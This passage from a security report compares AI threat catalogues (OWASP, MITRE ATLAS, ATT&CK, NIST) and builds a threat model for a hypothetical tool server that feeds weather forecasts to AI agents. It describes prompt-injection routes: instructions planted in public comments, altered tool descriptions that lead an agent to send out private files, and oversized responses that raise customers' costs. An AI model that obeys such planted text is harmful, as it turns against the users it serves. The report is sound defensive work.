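But records of incidents can mislead too. For the 2026 list, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These count for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote by practitioners counts for the rest. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean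 cases reach public databases. Another possible explanation is that public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in particular products, so a planted instruction that fools one company's assistant may never appear there.

In announcing the list, OWASP (2026) quotes its founder, Steve Wilson, who says the new method tests the community's expertise against real incidents. Giving the vote the most weight seems wise while the records are this uneven. But OWASP should describe the evidence for its other list more carefully. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks for agents "are not theoretical", but they name an incident for only six of them.

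The delay probably matters less for converters and registries than for tool servers. Attackers reach converters and registries mostly through malicious packages, stolen passwords and exposed services, which ATT&CK has covered for years. New ways to plant text for an agent to read appear much faster, and a tool server's developers can't safely wait for a criminal to use each one. For them, the best compromise seems to be ATLAS, where MITRE accepts laboratory demonstrations and labels them as such.

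### Coverage of the four kinds of component

The next table rates eight catalogues against three main threats to each kind of component:

- *Tools* such as converters and labelling tools face files that run code, hijacked machine learning libraries, and attempts to alter the data or models they pass on.
- *Infrastructure* such as registries and notebook servers faces break-ins, theft of models and replacement of stored models.
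- *Tool servers and plugins* face break-ins, malicious versions of the tool, and planted text that the server returns to an agent.
- *Learned rules* in ordinary products face poisoned examples, evasion and compromised build tools.

"Full" means the catalogue has a suitable entry for all three threats. "Partial" means it has one for some of them, or only a broad heading. P-SSCRM is not in the table because it lists safeguards rather than attacks.

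No catalogue fully covers all four kinds. ATLAS comes closest, and ATT&CK fills its one gap, so a team that reads both should find an entry for each of the twelve threats. The test is somewhat generous, since most of the twelve come from known incidents or from the catalogues themselves, and a different set would give different ratings.

| Catalogue | Tools | Infrastructure | Tool servers and plugins | Learned rules |
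|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Partial: poisoned data and models, but not unsafe files | Partial: altered models, but not break-ins | Partial: planted text, but not break-ins | Partial: poisoning and evasion, but not build tools |
| ATLAS | Full: unsafe files, malicious packages and poisoning | Full: exposed services, stolen models and replaced models | Full: exposed services, poisoned tools and planted text | Partial: poisoning and evasion, but an ordinary build tool is outside the AI supply chain |
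| ATT&CK | Partial: malicious files and packages, but not false labels | Partial: break-ins and theft, but not the poisoning of a model | Partial: break-ins and malicious packages, but unclear on servers that only pass text on | Partial: build tools, but not poisoned examples |
| OWASP draft for machine learning | Partial: poisoning and malicious packages, but no entry for files that run code | Full: exposed platforms, model theft and model poisoning | None: no entry for agents' tools | Full: evasion, poisoning and malicious packages |
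| OWASP list for language models | Partial: conversion and poisoning, under broad headings | Partial: platforms and substituted models, under a broad heading | Partial: planted text and the origin of tools, but not break-ins | None: written for language model applications |
| OWASP list for agents | None, unless an agent operates the tool | Partial: leaked credentials and agents' memory stores | Partial: poisoned tools and planted text, but not break-ins | None: written for agents |
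| Cisco framework | Full: tampered models, poisoned data and libraries with backdoors | Partial: model repositories and training systems, under broad headings | Partial: tampered tools and responses, under broad headings | Partial: poisoning and misleading inputs, but ordinary build tools may be outside its scope |
| OSC&R | Partial: malicious packages, but not poisoned data | Partial: build and deployment systems, but not altered models | Partial: malicious packages, but not planted text | Partial: build tools, but not poisoned examples or evasion |

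## How can a team assess the threats to a component that runs no model?

ATLAS and ATT&CK together have entries for most threats to non-model components, but a team still has to work out which entries matter for its own product. It can do this by writing a threat model, which describes one system, the threats to it and the planned response to each. Karagjaur points out in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025) that OWASP's list for language model applications only collects the top risks. Karagjaur instead starts from a system's assets, such as training data and model parameters, and matches attacks to each. A component with no model has few of those assets, so it is better to start from the component itself.

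The procedure below has seven steps. Most come from methods that security teams already use, though the combination is untested.

1. Draw where data, code and models enter and leave the component.
2. Record what runs while developers build it and what runs in use.
3. Go through an AI catalogue and check, for each entry, whether the component offers an asset, a form of access and a stage at which the attack could happen.
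4. Add threats from catalogues of ordinary and supply chain attacks.
5. List what the component could pass on to somebody else's model.
6. Give each threat an owner and a check.
7. Repeat the review when anyone adds a model.

Assessing a small component shouldn't take long. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to split up any system they can't cover in two hours, and to invite product owners and testers as well as developers and security staff.

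Temporal's *Durable MCP weather server*, a programming example, gives AI agents a forecast tool. The tool receives a latitude and longitude, looks up their region through the US National Weather Service, and then requests the forecast for that region. Suppose a small company runs a similar server, which contains no model, for other people's agents. The server stores recent forecasts, gives each customer an access key, and adds comments from volunteers, such as "hail on the coast road".

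### Drawing what goes in and out

Security teams usually draw a data-flow diagram. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, list its five kinds of element:

- *External entities* are people and systems outside the team's control. The weather server has three: customers' agents, the National Weather Service and the volunteers.
- *Processes* do the work. Here there is one, the server program.
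- *Data stores* hold information, in this case the saved forecasts, the comments, the customers' keys and a log of requests.
- *Data flows* are the arrows between the other elements.
- *Trust boundaries* separate areas that the team trusts to different degrees. The company would draw one around its own machines.

The diagram is simple enough for people with no security training to help with it, and it shows every place where outsiders' data crosses the boundary. But Sion and colleagues argue that it leaves out too much. It doesn't show whether a program will treat data as data or as code, which is a particular problem for a tool server. An arrow labelled "comment" looks the same whether a person will read the comment or a language model might follow it as an instruction. The weather company can fix this by labelling each arrow with who supplied the text and what will read it.

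A team needs a separate diagram for code, because a diagram of the running server won't show how the libraries got there. Like the first diagram, the second would show no models moving between parts of the system. It would trace the code from the public package repository through the build tools to the company's machines.

### Bills of materials

For the second step, the team needs a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, ideally with exact versions. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from a Washington think tank, compares it to a list of ingredients. If somebody reports a hijacked library, the weather company can search its list instead of its machines.

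The list doesn't show whether an ingredient is safe. It also usually covers only what the company ships, not the tools used to build it, so it could easily have missed the compromised security scanner in the LiteLLM attack. The team should therefore keep a second list of everything that runs during the build and note which passwords each tool can read.

FDD wants American agencies to demand an AI bill of materials too. This would record where training data came from, which earlier models a model descends from, and which third parties connect to the system. The weather server's own entry would be almost blank, but "no models, no training data, version 1.0" still gives customers a dated claim they can check. A customer's AI bill of materials should list the weather server as an outside tool. For the spam filter that ships one number as its threshold, an AI bill could record the messages used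 to set that number. An ordinary list of software has no obvious place for them. Neither kind of bill covers text that arrives later, such as tomorrow's comments.

Some evidence suggests that teams need these lists as well as a diagram. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three AI-specific methods on a small company's system for processing customers' emails. None of the methods identified a supply chain threat, although one draws on ATLAS, which has an entry on the subject. None had a way to draw a third-party library or a container image. The researchers analysed only the parts of the system that involved a language model, which may partly explain these omissions, but a team that relied on an AI-specific method could limit its analysis in the same way.

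### Going through the AI catalogues

The third step is quick for the weather server. The team can mark evasion, extraction and membership inference "not applicable, because version 1.0 makes no predictions".

Several entries remain because an agent reads what the server sends. A volunteer's comment could contain an instruction, and so could the forecast tool's description if an intruder or a dishonest employee changed it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, found 57 threats across five parts of such a system, including the server, the model and outside data stores. They rated poisoned tool descriptions the most serious threat on the customer's side.

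Costs are easier to overlook. If an attacker gets the server to return a 100,000-word comment, customers may pay for their models to process it. The ATLAS entry for attacks that increase a victim's costs applies indirectly here.

### Adding ordinary threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a set of six categories from Microsoft, named after their initials. The definitions below paraphrase Microsoft.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the weather server |
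|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | A stranger uses a customer's stolen key |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder changes a stored forecast from storm to sunshine |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A volunteer denies having posted a false flood report |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A leaked log shows which places a customer's users asked about |
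| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable | A flood of requests stops the server from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | A volunteer's account gains control of the server's settings |

The team takes each element of the diagram and considers the threat categories that apply to it. Spoofing, for example, applies to processes and external entities, while tampering applies to processes, data stores and data flows. This is more systematic than asking people to think of threats. A Microsoft employee reports that the company used to have staff brainstorm threats and found that it "works a lot better with some structure".

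A team using STRIDE will quickly consider the log of requests, which a review based only on AI attacks could miss. An agent that checks the weather in Lisbon for the same week every morning has probably revealed its user's holiday plans. Huang and colleagues cite work by Yao and others showing that the operator of a tool server can infer private facts from the pattern of calls alone. The company should therefore delete the log after a short time, even if it trusts its own staff.

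STRIDE is weaker on planted instructions, because the server stores and returns the comment as designed and nobody has tampered with anything. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns more generally, based on a test on power grid equipment, that STRIDE works well for single components but can miss threats that arise only between them.

The categories are also broad. "Tampering" covers both a changed forecast and a hijacked library, which need different defences, so the team should next look up specific techniques in ATT&CK. OSC&R, the more detailed catalogue of supply chain attacks, can help with the build tools.

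A team may find a few more threats in a list written for tool servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of such servers, includes "token passthrough", where a server takes the caller's credential and uses it to make requests to another service. That service's records then attribute the requests to the caller. The weather server has no reason to do this, since the National Weather Service doesn't need the customer's credential. An automatic check of outgoing requests could confirm that none of them contain it.

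### What the server could pass on

In the fifth step, the team lists the indirect threats: planted comments, altered descriptions, oversized responses and false forecasts. A false forecast can cause harm without any manipulative wording. If an agent schedules deliveries by the weather, a wrong number is enough to send the vans into a storm.

The company can't assume that customers will catch these. Huang and colleagues tested seven programs that connect agents to tool servers, and five had no fixed check for suspicious tool descriptions. Some programs ask the user to approve each call but show part of the request only if the user scrolls sideways.

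The weather company can't make a customer's agent safe, but it can put comments in a separate field marked "from the public", limit their length and let customers turn them off. It should also tell customers in writing that they are responsible for what their agents do with the text.

### Owners, checks and the finished list

A threat with no owner tends to remain unresolved. In the survey by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, developers said they would need clear ownership, templates and a connection to their existing task tracker. Each threat should have a particular person or role as its owner and a check that can fail, such as a build that stops when a library's hash is wrong, rather than a general instruction like "be careful with libraries".

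Each entry should also describe an attack that could happen. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports a study in which a team in the car industry used STRIDE and documented 27 threats. Fifteen of them lacked enough detail, usually because they left out the attack scenario or the weakness. A second team used a variant designed to produce fewer threats and documented 13. Neither team listed a threat that was wrong, so the main difficulty seems to have been describing threats in enough detail for someone to act on them.

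The seventh step depends on somebody noticing a change. If the company later has a hosted language model summarise the comments, a planted comment would reach the company's own model before any customer's, and prompt injection would apply directly. The last row of the list guards against missing such a change by making the build fail.

| Threat | Source catalogue | Owner | Control and check |
|---|---|---|---|
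| Instruction planted in a comment | ATLAS: AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Comments editor; customers for their own agents | Mark and separate public text; test with a harmless planted instruction |
| Altered tool description | ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Release manager | Second person approves changes; compare the live text with the approved text every hour |
| Oversized response | ATLAS: Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Lead developer | Limit the length; test with a very long comment |
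| Hijacked library or build tool | ATT&CK: Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Release manager | Pin versions and hashes; keep publishing passwords away from other tools |
| Break-in through the web interface | ATT&CK: Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Operations | Install security fixes; commission a yearly outside test |
| False forecast in the store | STRIDE: tampering | Operations | Restrict write access; compare a sample with the original source |
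| Leaked keys or request log | STRIDE: information disclosure | Operations | Delete old logs; confirm each month that they are gone |
| Flood of requests | STRIDE: denial of service | Operations | Limit requests per customer; run a load test |
| Evasion, extraction and membership inference | NIST taxonomy | Product owner | Not applicable to version 1.0; fail the build if it adds a model or a connection to one |

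### Does AI need catalogues of its own?

The weather server's list draws on AI catalogues and ordinary ones, and security specialists disagree about whether the two should be separate.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong, 2026) argues that traditional methods fail to deal with the probabilistic behaviour of AI because they assume a deterministic system, which does the same thing every time. It reports that an adapted version of STRIDE helped cut the success rate of attacks on one chatbot from 80% to 15%, but the result doesn't show that a team using ordinary STRIDE would have done worse.

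Defenders share clues to known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) calls for new kinds of clue for AI, along with ways to measure how closely a new model or dataset resembles a known bad one. Such measures would help find backdoored models that somebody has trained further, which a search by hash misses.

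In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalogue 38 threats to tool servers. They argue that ATT&CK describes actions on a computer system and can't express an attack that works through the meaning of a text. They say a team would have to record a poisoned tool description as Supply Chain Compromise, "even though the mechanism is entirely different". Part of this argument is now out of date, because MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK seven months later. Shen and colleagues also left ATLAS out of their comparison of existing frameworks, which makes the gap look wider than it was.

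FDD, by contrast, holds that agents are software and that existing security frameworks should be the starting point. It contends that most agent failures are "authority failures", where somebody allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. Limiting permissions is a very old defence, and it works whether the agent misbehaves because of a planted comment or a programmer's mistake. However, FDD gives no count to support "most". It also asks for ATLAS to cover agents more fully, so it doesn't reject separate catalogues altogether.

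Real intrusions give this side some support. Nearly every step in the ShadowRay and LiteLLM attacks was ordinary, such as finding an exposed service, stealing a password or running commands. A separate list also creates an organisational risk. If a company's AI group reads ATLAS and its network group reads ATT&CK, each may assume that the other is looking after the weather server. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

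Attack counts depend on what people collected, so they don't settle the dispute. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks on AI, of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. Because it covers only adversarial attacks, that dataset would leave out many ordinary break-ins. Huang and colleagues cite a survey by Hasan and others that is closer to the weather server's case. It found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source tool servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. On those figures, a team would be unwise to leave out either kind of threat.

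Much of the disagreement goes away if a team treats an attack as a chain of steps and describes each step with whichever catalogue fits best. *ISADM* (2025) applies STRIDE to a diagram, then matches the threats with known attacker techniques from ATT&CK to build possible attack paths. Teams can combine ATT&CK with ATLAS in the same way. An intruder might break into the weather server through its web interface (ATT&CK), then rewrite the tool description (ATLAS) to get a customer's agent to send out private files (ATLAS). Someone without any knowledge of language models could stop this attack by fixing the web interface.

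The planted comment has a much shorter attack chain, since the attacker only has to post a comment, as any volunteer may. There is no ordinary intrusion to stop, so a team without an entry for this kind of attack could easily miss it. This is the best argument for keeping separate AI concepts. But a company doesn't necessarily need separate reviews. A single list for each product, with entries from both catalogues, avoids most of the extra organisational work. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, likewise recommends assessing ATLAS as a complement to ATT&CK. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise".

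### Do catalogues help people find threats?

There is little direct evidence that threat catalogues make a risk assessment more effective. Much of it comes from air traffic management, where *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* examined whether they do, and whether it matters if they are specific to the industry.

In one experiment from that field, 15 professionals assessed the security of a remotely operated control tower. Some had a 155-page catalogue written for air traffic, some had a general one of about 2,500 pages, and some had none. Independent specialists graded the results. Among participants who already knew about security, those with a catalogue received higher grades for the threats and defences they identified. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison was between four people with a catalogue and five without. The experiment couldn't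 establish whether people without security training can use a catalogue to match specialists working without one.

The researchers also gave each of nine pairs of students one of the two catalogues. The students considered the shorter, specific catalogue more useful, but the quality of their work didn't clearly differ between the two. Since every pair had a catalogue, this part of the study doesn't show whether having one helps.

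The evidence for diagrams is no stronger. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students a list of real and invented threats to sort. Students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, did not do significantly better when they also had a data-flow diagram. However, the study tested how well people judge a finished list of threats, and the weather company would use its diagram mainly to write the list.

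The evidence on AI catalogues is mostly opinion. Seven developers rated the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried, and preferred the one that draws on ATLAS. They had read a report on the results but had not used the methods themselves. The preferred method was also the only one with its own software tool. None of these studies compared teams that had ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy with teams that had neither.

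In the meantime, a team could think of threats first and then check a catalogue for any it has missed. Experienced analysts said they preferred this order in interviews with air traffic specialists. Beginners are more likely to need the catalogue from the start. One participant in the experiment saw people with the general catalogue get lost in it and keep returning to the same two or three items.
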